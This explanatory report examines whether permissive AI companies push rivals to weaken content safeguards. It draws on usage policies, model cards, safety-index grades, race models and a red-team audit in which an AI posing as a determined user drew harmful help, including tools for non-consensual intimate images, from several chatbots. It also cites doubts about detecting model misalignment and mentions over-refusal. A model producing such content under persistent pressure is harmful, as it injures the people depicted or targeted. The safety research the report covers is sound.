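# How AI companies differ on content safeguards, and whether permissive rivals lower the standard

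## What a safety posture is and how competitors could change it

AI companies set different limits on what their models may produce. Some chatbots will write erotica for adults and some image tools will draw living politicians, for example, while others refuse. A company's safety posture is what it says publicly, and does in practice, about limiting what its models produce and what people use them for. Content safeguards are the measures that stop a model from producing certain material: training it to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, checking users' ages, and acting against the accounts of people who break the rules. A permissive company allows more than most of its competitors, and a strict company allows less. Neither term is a judgement of quality, since a strict product may also refuse lawful and harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

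Safety postures might spread from one company to another. If a company wins customers by allowing more, its rivals may allow more to win them back, and safeguards may weaken across the industry. This process is called a race to the bottom.

Ten developers supply most of the evidence on whether this happens. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds Gemini. Meta puts its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok, which answers users in public on the social network X. Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap reasoning model. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models. Z.ai and Moonshot, both in Beijing, develop the GLM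 and Kimi models respectively. Mistral and the four Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

xAI has changed hands and names. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. It became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, a change that Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, traced to President Trump's preference for the term "Super Intelligence". Most of its record on content dates from its time as xAI.

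### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image tool to show her without clothes. The result would be non-consensual intimate imagery: a sexual or nude image of a real, identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. A company can stop the request at several points, and OpenAI describes most of them in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026. A system card, or model card, is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a newer card, for version 2.6.)

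A safety posture starts with the usage policy, in which a company sets out what customers may use a model for. The company can draw the line at nudity, at underwear or at anything suggestive. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August, bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. Musk's company therefore forbids this request too, at least in its written policy.

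The next layer is the training data, which OpenAI filters with classifiers to reduce explicit material. A model trained on few nudes tends to draw them badly. A permissive company can leave lawful adult material in, but it then depends on later layers to prevent explicit images of real people.

When the request arrives at OpenAI, a language model checks it against the policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules, before the image model runs. If the request passes, a second model, called a monitor, examines the words and the uploaded photograph together, because "make it a beach day" is harmless with a picture of a dog and less so with a picture of a colleague in office clothes. How strict or permissive the system is depends mostly on how much evidence it requires before blocking a request. A system that blocks at the first hint of trouble will also stop a shop that wants its own swimwear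 catalogue retouched, while one that waits for strong evidence will let through users who have learned to phrase things politely.

The monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and can catch content that careful wording concealed. A company that wants a faster, cheaper or more permissive product can reduce these checks or drop them.

Companies also choose whom a restriction covers and where it applies. After the Grok images of January 2026, xAI stopped the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this restriction applied to all users, including paying ones. TechSpot reported a narrower promise that same week about generating such pictures, which X said it would block in regions where the law forbids it.

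Some measures work only after the content has been made. SpaceXSI can suspend or close the accounts of users who break its policy, and it reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI attaches provenance data and an invisible watermark to its images. A watermark doesn't help the colleague when the picture first appears, but it may help her show later that the picture is synthetic.

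Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can leave out the request check, the monitor and the account rules. Only the safety training is built into the downloaded model, and a skilled user can alter that too.

### Words, documents and products

A company's statements, published documents and product behaviour can conflict, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

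Statements are the least informative part of a safety posture. In its *Usage Policies* (2026), effective 20 November, OpenAI says it wants safe use of its tools "while maximizing your control over how you use them". SpaceXSI's policy says it aims "to maximize your control over how you use our Service". A reader could not tell from those sentences which company had the permissive reputation. The prohibitions are not much more informative. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* of January 2025 banned pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualisation of children. A year later, Grok produced sexualised images of minors, which Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) called an apparent violation of the company's own rules.

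A company's published safety documents can make it look safer or less safe than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports grades from a panel of seven experts for nine of the ten developers (all but Moonshot). It found that five had published a safety framework, a written plan for which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. xAI was one of the five, but the panel gave it an F for current harms. Alibaba's cloud division had no such framework but got a higher grade in that category, a C-, partly because its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks. The category also covers privacy and military use, so these grades don't measure content safeguards alone.

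### Why a rival's choice might matter

The theory of such races grew out of the fear that powerful AI could cause a disaster, a much larger concern than images. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a team that lowers *s* improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

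Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They describe a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions slightly, the others respond, and the trimming continues until nobody gains by it. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level, or chance of avoiding disaster, is μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, μ measures how much capability counts compared with skimping on safety, and *e* is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, for teams that do not mind who wins, to 1, for teams that find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero.

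If the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

In that model, the prize is being first and the loss is a catastrophe that ruins the winner's own project, whereas with sexual images the prize is customers and the harm falls mostly on people who aren't customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, brought the argument closer to ordinary business in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treated responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting, and set out the payoffs for two companies in a table.

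The table below has that form, with invented numbers. Companies A and B each earn 10 when both are strict. A company that loosens alone takes customers worth 5 from its rival but loses 2 to complaints, lawsuits and lost goodwill. The rival loses another 1 because the public grows warier of AI products in general. When both loosen, no customers move, and each company earns 3 less than when both are strict.

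| Invented profits | B is strict | B is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 13 |
| **A is permissive** | A 13, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

Loosening raises A's payoff from 10 to 13 if B is strict, and from 4 to 7 if B is permissive. A gains 3 either way, so it loosens. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 7 when they could have had 10. Each company gains by loosening because the customers it wins (5) are worth more to it than the trouble it brings on itself (2). These payoffs don't include the harm to the colleague in the photograph unless somebody makes a company pay for it.

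Any extra cost above 3 for being permissive reverses the result. Suppose a regulator catches one in five permissive companies and fines each one it catches 20. The expected fine is 4, so a company now earns more by being strict, whether its rival is strict (10 rather than 9) or permissive (4 rather than 3). If the regulator catches only one in ten, the expected fine is 2 and both companies become permissive again.

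The risk of losing a customer can also keep a company strict. Suppose each company has one cautious client worth 4, perhaps a school system, that leaves for a strict rival if its supplier loosens but stays if no strict rival exists. A lone permissive company then earns 9 and its strict rival 8. A earns more by being strict whether B is strict (10 rather than 9) or permissive (8 rather than 7). *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) contains a harsher version, in which an unsafe developer that is caught loses all its customers and earns nothing.

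If a legal duty applies to both companies, it removes the permissive row and column and leaves each company with 10. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes how hard it is to apply such a duty beyond a single state's borders.

Under some penalties, a company's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the penalty of 4 falls only on a company that is permissive alone, because regulators and reporters lose interest once everyone does it. A then prefers to be strict if B is strict (10 against 9) and permissive if B is permissive (7 against 4). Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B stays strict. Strictness is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) to A, and permissiveness 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so A stays strict only if *p* is above 0.75. Askell and colleagues give the general form of this comparison, and it is why they put trust between developers first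 among the conditions for cooperation. They argue that a company can build that trust by being open about its intentions and conduct. Armstrong and colleagues' warning is about openness about capability, so the two results are compatible.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race game responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This gives some support for the ratchet, though the participants had no colleagues, customers or lawyers to influence them. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, however, Ord argues that companies racing to human-level AI are unlikely to reach very low safety, because all of them have better options, such as an enforceable agreement to publish safety research. That argument depends on the companies' own fear of disaster.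 It is weaker for content than for catastrophe because a company has less to fear from making offensive pictures.

### Predictions that compete with the race

Customers want different things. A bank buying a coding assistant has no use for a flirtatious chatbot, and someone who wants that chatbot won't care about the bank's audit requirements. If few customers would ever switch, the 5 points that moved in the invented table would shrink to about 1, and loosening safeguards would cost a company more than it brought in. A strict company could then keep its safeguards even as a permissive one prospered, and the gap between companies would stay wide for years.

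Strictness might also become a selling point, as with the school system above. A permissive rival would then help strict companies, which should keep or tighten their safeguards and advertise them. But such advertising is poor evidence that a company is strict. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can seldom judge how safe an AI system is, and a company may profit from a strict reputation it has not earned. One concern among the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was "safety-washing", in which companies market a product as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

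A third possibility is that a permissive company causes a scandal and the scandal leads to a law. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. On this view, the permissive company indirectly raises the standard for everyone. Companies would probably tighten their safeguards together, close to the date of the law, and perhaps only where it applies, as X did with its regional block. Governments may not move fast enough, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's index to suggest that voluntary commitments had begun to erode before anything durable had replaced them.

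Different predictions may hold for different products. The law could set a minimum standard for safeguards against sexual images of real people, while companies compete freely over romantic chatbots for consenting adults. Not all such competition would be bad. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war has the same structure as a race to the bottom and that shoppers mostly benefit. Users would benefit in much the same way if companies competed to stop refusing harmless requests.

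### The four-part test

A case counts as a race to the bottom if it meets four conditions:

1. The permissive company gains something by being permissive, such as users, revenue or investment.
2. Rivals then loosen their own safeguards.
3. Evidence shows that the permissive company was the reason.
4. Other causes do not explain the change.

Loosening by itself meets only the second. Imagine that company A launches a looser image tool in January and gains a million users, and that in April company B starts to allow pictures of adults in swimwear. The timing is consistent with a race, but B may have had other reasons. Clothing shops may have been complaining for a year, a new government may have taken office denouncing overcautious AI, or B's engineers may have built a filter that can tell a catalogue photograph from a picture of a colleague edited to remove their clothes. With such a filter,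 B could allow more images and protect people just as well as before.

A system may block fewer requests because its filters are better. OpenAI tested two of its systems on a set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The older one, ChatGPT Images 2.0, blocked 23.1% of the prompts and let an unsafe image through in 1.64% of cases. The newer one, the Sunburst model in version 2.5, blocked 21.9% and let an unsafe image through in 1.09%. Someone who counted only blocked requests would have concluded that the safeguards had loosened. The fall in unsafe images is not statistically significant, so the figures do not establish that the newer system is safer, only that less blocking need not mean more harm. For sexual content, Sunburst blocked slightly more than its predecessor (89.1% against 87.6%) and let through fewer unsafe images (0.52% against 2.07%). However, those percentages are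 consistent with a set of as few as 193 prompts, in which case the difference would be one unsafe image against four.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because companies rarely explain why they change their safeguards. A statement from an executive or an internal message that names the rival would be strong evidence. A competitor clause, which lets a company relax a safety commitment if rivals do not match it, shows that the company has considered loosening its safeguards in response to a rival, though not that it has done so. Comparing B with other companies helps with the fourth condition. If companies that do not compete with A loosened their safeguards at the same time as B, a shared cause such as politics becomes more likely. The race explanation becomes more likely if only A's closest competitors loosened theirs, and did so on the feature that brought A its users.

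Cases can also be evidence against a race. If the permissive company gains nothing, its rivals have no reason to follow. If it gains and they keep or tighten their safeguards, the prediction has failed in that case, unless a law already barred them from loosening. Their restraint would then be little evidence of how they would have responded to competition.

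## What companies publish about their safeguards

A usage policy is the easiest safeguard for a company to adopt, since it takes some lawyers' time and requires no changes to the model. It still gives users, regulators and courts something to hold the company to. Policies are also public and dated, so if competition were pushing companies to allow more, changes in the wording might show it.

### Usage policies on four subjects

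Five of the ten developers have general policies for their own services that can be compared directly. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that records changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's current text dates from 20 November, and SpaceXSI's from August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old, but its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* add detail on what the chatbot should avoid. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) took effect in November 2025, and ConductAtlas lists a newer version from June 2026.

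| Company and date of text | Sexual content | Real people's likenesses | Weapons | Political material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 Nov 2026 | Bans depictions of sex acts, fetish content and erotic chat | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery, tools for making it, and deceptive impersonation | Bans designing, making, modifying or testing weapons of any kind | Bans deception, voter suppression and disguised mass messages; no ban on open campaigning |
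| OpenAI, 20 Nov 2026 | Bans sexual violence and sexual content for minors; no general ban for adults | Bans non-consensual intimate content, and likenesses used without consent that could pass as authentic | Bans developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference |
| Google, 17 Dec 2024 | Bans explicit content, such as pornography; exceptions possible for art, science and education | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery and deceptive impersonation | No weapons clause; the Gemini guidelines rule out guides for building weapons | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
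| SpaceXSI, 14 Aug 2026 | Bans sexualising children; no general ban on adult content | Bans nudifying real people, pornographic likenesses and deceptive impersonation | Names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons | No specific clause |
| Mistral AI, 28 Nov 2025 | Bans child sexual abuse material; no general ban on adult content | Bans intimate images without the explicit consent of everyone involved, and impersonation | Bans content related to weapons development and warfare | Bans deliberate falsehoods that undermine a civic or political process |

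All five companies forbid the picture of the undressed colleague. SpaceXSI's wording is in one respect the strictest, because its ban on nudifying real people has no exception for consent, while Mistral allows an intimate image if everyone involved explicitly consents. The companies' written rules barely differ on the subject that has caused the worst scandal, so any race to the bottom on such images would have to show up in what their products generate.

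The companies disagree about fiction for adults. Anthropic and Google prohibit erotica, while the other three don't list it among their prohibitions, though their models can still refuse to write it.

The usual order of strict and permissive companies does not hold for politics. OpenAI, whose written rules on sexual content are among the more permissive, has the strictest rules on campaigning of the five companies. Suppose a campaign volunteer wants 500 messages, each tailored to a different voter, urging people to support a candidate. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* ban producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so OpenAI forbids the job even if every word is true. Anthropic's election rules would allow it if the messages were accurate and did not hide that a machine wrote them. Google, SpaceXSI and Mistral have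 no rule against open campaigning either.

The weapons clauses differ mostly in breadth. Anthropic explicitly bars customers from developing targeting and fire-control software, whereas SpaceXSI's list doesn't cover conventional missiles, which would fall under its general rules against breaking the law and harming people. But the companies that ban the most also reserve the right to make exceptions. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI approves national security work case by case.

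Mistral AI's policy forbids content related to warfare, but the policy does not apply to the company's open-source models or to products that run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. This helps explain how the company can earn 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from defence, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the agency, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business."

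Meta is harder to place because it spreads its rules over several documents. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military uses of that open-weight model, and separate terms cover developers who connect to models that Meta hosts. Reuters revealed the rules for what Meta's own chatbots could say to users, in a story Dawn published as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. Meta told Reuters it had removed some passages but declined to provide the revised document.

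Readers can learn more about Chinese developers' safeguards from government documents than from the companies' own. The Future of Life Institute lists binding Chinese rules that require providers to assess a service's security before launch, label synthetic content and make their models refuse certain requests. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to do the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met the binding rules, and penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. If a Chinese company keeps its filters while an American rival drops its own, it may be because Chinese rules require them.

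### How the policies have changed

Two of the five companies have clearly changed their wording on these subjects, in opposite directions. An earlier Anthropic policy forbade users to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby officials. The current policy is looser and forbids only deceptive or disruptive political uses. SpaceXSI, a rival, is more permissive still and has no political clause, but nothing connects this to Anthropic's change. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes a revision of its rules to user feedback, product changes, regulation and the company's own enforcement priorities. OpenAI, which competes with SpaceXSI for ordinary users much more directly than Anthropic does, has kept the campaigning ban that was already in its October 2025 policy. If a permissive rival had caused Anthropic's change, OpenAI would probably have loosened its rules first.

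SpaceXSI has tightened its published policy, moving it closer to those of its stricter rivals. The January 2025 version left users free to use the service "as you see fit", subject to conditions, and its ban on pornographic likenesses did not mention undressing people. The current version drops "as you see fit" and adds the clause on nudifying. ConductAtlas first captured that clause on 12 July 2026, but it may have been added earlier.

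A company can also reword a policy without changing its rules. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced the December 2024 rewrite, which explicitly named non-consensual intimate imagery for the first time. Google said the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement, though a reader comparing the two versions would have concluded that the rules had become stricter.

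Enforcement figures might answer such questions, but companies publish few. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers all violations, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it can't show how strictly the company polices any one kind of content.

### What model cards report, and when

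Outsiders usually have to rely on the model card for evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI's card for its image tool gives the rate of blocked prompts and the rate of unsafe images that got through. An outsider needs both to check whether the safeguards have loosened.

Comparisons of testing across companies tend to cover weapons, hacking and loss of control more than sexual images or political persuasion. The Risk Assessment category in the Future of Life Institute's index covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers try to draw those capabilities out, and the role of outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The leading companies test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which aren't trained to refuse, because refusals would hide what a model could do if someone got round its safeguards. The panel found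 Google's model cards slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessments, and the four companies with an F provided little or nothing to assess.

Outside testing is more limited than the number of named partners suggests. Almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay some of their outside testers. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models that the panel examined. In such a trial, one group uses the AI and another uses only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how far each gets with a task that could lead to serious harm. Without a trial, a company can report that its model answers difficult questions about viruses, but not whether those answers would help anyone make a virus.

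The timing of tests also matters. Only OpenAI disclosed when its external testing took place relative to use of the model inside the company, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. This candour probably exposed OpenAI to more criticism. Companies that said nothing may have done the same or worse, but reviewers had no disclosure from them to criticise.

AI companies have published some model cards late and others not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card in April. That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without safety documentation. The gaps at Google and OpenAI came first, which counts against blaming xAI for them. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still asking DeepSeek and Alibaba to begin publishing system cards and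 basic evaluations.

Companies can also publish a chatbot's system prompt, which is the standing text the model receives before the user's first message, and a behaviour specification, which describes how the developer wants the model to act. Anthropic publishes both, and OpenAI publishes only the specification. xAI has released some of its system prompts but no specification, and the other six graded companies publish neither.

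### How the AI Safety Index works

The index is the broadest attempt to turn this information into grades. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well.

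The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American scale, in which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is zero. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may give the most weight to benchmarks and another to lawsuits. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

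The table gives the overall scores and, separately, the grades for Current Harms, which come closest to content safeguards.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current Harms, winter 2025 | Current Harms, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | C |
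| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | not graded | F |

Current Harms combines four groups of safety benchmarks with watermarking, privacy, protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, each company's record of incidents, and military use. Companies differed most on the benchmarks, and incidents then lowered some of their ratings. The reviewers cited Grok's mass production of sexualised images, the lawsuit Adam Raine's family brought against OpenAI over his death, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. The institute warns that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the extent of harm.

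Current Harms is one of six domains, so it has a limited effect on the overall score, which mostly reflects things other than what a chatbot will or won't produce. If Anthropic's B- in Current Harms became a zero, its overall score would fall by about 0.45, to roughly 2.2, and it would still rank second. If xAI's F became a B-, its overall score would rise to about 1.1, a D.

Many of those other things are forms of disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators fall under Information Sharing, and reviewers can assess tests and frameworks only if companies describe them. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. A secretive company would therefore do badly even if it were careful, and until someone found out, a company might do well on the strength of good documents it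 ignored.

The institute is also an advocacy group, and Axios noted that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Some of the indicators reflect that outlook. One is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit for users like a bank that builds its own filters, but it hardly applies to people who download a model to avoid filters.

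A ranking of models by their openness to lawful speech reverses part of this order. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), writing for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that promotes freedom of expression, compared eight models on their policies, transparency about training and moderation, and responses to controversial but lawful requests. xAI's Grok 4 came first, though no model performed excellently, and the models from Alibaba and DeepSeek came last. DeepSeek's model was among the most restrictive about lawful speech, yet DeepSeek also got a D- for Current Harms in the other ranking. A company can be strict about politics and lax about dangerous requests, which a single scale from strict to permissive would not show.

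### What the change since winter can show

Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both editions, one rose (Meta), three kept their letter grade (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba) and four fell (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek). Seven of the eight numerical scores fell, and the average dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. The letter grades are a rough guide to these changes, since OpenAI lost its C+ over 0.03 of a point, while Alibaba lost 0.11 and kept its D-.

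The scores can't establish a race to the bottom in which xAI weakens its safeguards and other companies follow. The institute added two indicators between the editions, on incidents and on military use, so the later grades partly measure different things. Two reviewers left and one joined, and each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence. The companies also released new models between the editions. Any of these changes could lower a score by a few hundredths even if no company weakened a safeguard.

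The grades in individual domains fit a race over content even less well. Four companies rose in Current Harms (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba), two stayed level and two fell, although both new indicators were added to that domain and might have been expected to lower the grades. xAI already had an F there in winter, and its overall score fell largely because of governance (from a D to an F) and information sharing (from a C to a D). It had also stopped answering the survey. This doesn't prove that content safeguards improved, because the comparison has the same flaws in both directions, but it gives no sign that xAI's poor record on content dragged its rivals down.

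When the panel warned of a "collective race to the bottom", it was referring to safety frameworks and to the pledges to pause development that several companies had weakened.

### Who signed the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. None of the four Chinese developers was among the first signatories, and in December the Future of Life Institute was still urging three of them, along with Meta, to consider signing.

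Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral signed everything and finished last in the index, while Meta came fourth without signing anything. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral had published no safety framework, which does not necessarily breach the safety chapter it signed. The chapter asks signatories to write a framework, but it applies only to the most powerful models and requires companies to give the framework to the EU's AI Office rather than publish it in full.

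The code also has limited relevance to the colleague's photograph, because a company could meet its safety chapter's risk assessment requirements and still run an image tool with weak safeguards. Every signatory to that chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

### Where the top-graded company falls short

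Anthropic has the highest grade for Information Sharing, a B+, so its documents are a fair test of what good disclosure can achieve. The Future of Life Institute's panel judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed of the five, with defined risk tiers and provisions for outside review of its risk reports. One reviewer also credited it with strong tests for misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

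METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in the risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

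These criticisms concern large-scale risks rather than sexual images or election material, so they can't be used to judge Anthropic's content safeguards. But they show that a company can describe its precautions better than anyone else in the industry and still leave outsiders unable to confirm that they work. Most of Anthropic's competitors publish less, so outsiders have even less to check.

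## What tests of the chatbots show

Outsiders can test chatbots without the companies' cooperation by sending the same requests to several products and counting how many each one answers. By reputation, Claude refuses the most and Grok the least. Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support this, but the order changes with the subject, and sometimes with whether the testers used a company's app or connected to its model directly.

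### How four chatbots stood up to determined users

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University, is the broadest comparison of harmful answers. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026 on six of the seven categories of harm in Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill that would give chatbot companies safety duties: non-consensual intimate images, bullying of children, encouraging children to harm themselves, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism. They left out the seventh, child sexual abuse material, for legal reasons.

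They chose ten harmful outputs within those six categories and tried to obtain each one three times in English and three times in French. An AI model played a determined user for up to 20 turns, and a second AI model judged every reply. A refusal scored 0. Any other reply was marked from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was (*c*) and from 1 to 5 for how specific it was (*s*), and its score was (*c* + *s* − 2)/8. A conversation counted as a failure of the safeguards once a reply reached 0.75, for example with a 4 on both marks. Human editors reviewed transcripts to check that the judge's errors were rare.

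The testers tried each chatbot both in its public app and through its API where they could. An API lets outside developers build products on a model. Each percentage below comes from 60 conversations.

| Chatbot | Harmful answers through the API | Harmful answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

Overall, 145 of the 420 conversations (35%) ended in harmful content. Ordinary users would see it far less often, since these conversations were deliberate attempts to get it.

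Claude's results fit Anthropic's strict reputation, but Gemini did worse than Google's fairly strict written rules would suggest. Through their APIs, Claude failed 1 time in 60 and Gemini 37 times in 60, a gap much too large to be chance. The Claude and Meta AI apps differed by only one conversation, which could be chance. The audit mostly covered the smaller models that free users get, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so it provides little evidence about the companies' most capable models.

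The safeguards did badly on intimate images, although all four companies' rules or the law would seem to make these an easy case. The testers asked for help making such images, including finding tools, not for the images themselves. ChatGPT helped in all six attempts in its app and all six through its API, and Gemini's API also helped in all six. Claude's app helped in four of six, its only failures in the whole audit, although Anthropic's usage policy bans tools for making such images. Meta AI helped in two of six. Steel and colleagues thought this material less dangerous than the self-harm content they obtained, because a pointer to a tool is of limited use by itself.

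Repeating a test often changed its result. In 27% of cases, some attempts to get the same harmful output in the same language and product succeeded while others didn't. This happened in half of Gemini's cases but only 5% of those for Claude's API. Google also released a new model during the audit, so the testers reran the API tests. The safeguards' overall failure rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but failures on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while failures on bullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Testing either category alone would have given a misleading picture of the overall change.

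The audit left out Grok, which had too few users to qualify. It therefore can't show how the company with the most permissive reputation compares with these four.

### What an app can add to a weak model

Filters can make an app safer than the model inside it. The best evidence for this in the audit is Meta AI, whose app automatically blocked 87% of the conversations. Steel and colleagues concluded that such protections can make up for a model's weaknesses.

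The researchers could not test Meta's model without the app, so they don't know how weak it was. About eight conversations got past the block, and three of those ended in harmful content. That hints that the underlying model is permissive, but eight conversations are too few to establish it.

The block often stopped a conversation at a harmless opening message and then locked the account for 24 hours. The audit did not count refusals of harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Some of Meta AI's good result probably reflects over-refusal.

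ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but the app mostly used GPT-5.3-mini and the API used GPT-5.3-chat, so the improvement may come from the app's protections, the model, or both. Gemini's app showed no sign of added protection. Claude's model refused nearly everything by itself, so its app had little to add.

An app's filters protect only the people who use that app. A start-up that builds a companion chatbot through an API gets the minimal filtering that the model's maker leaves on, and has to add any other filters itself.

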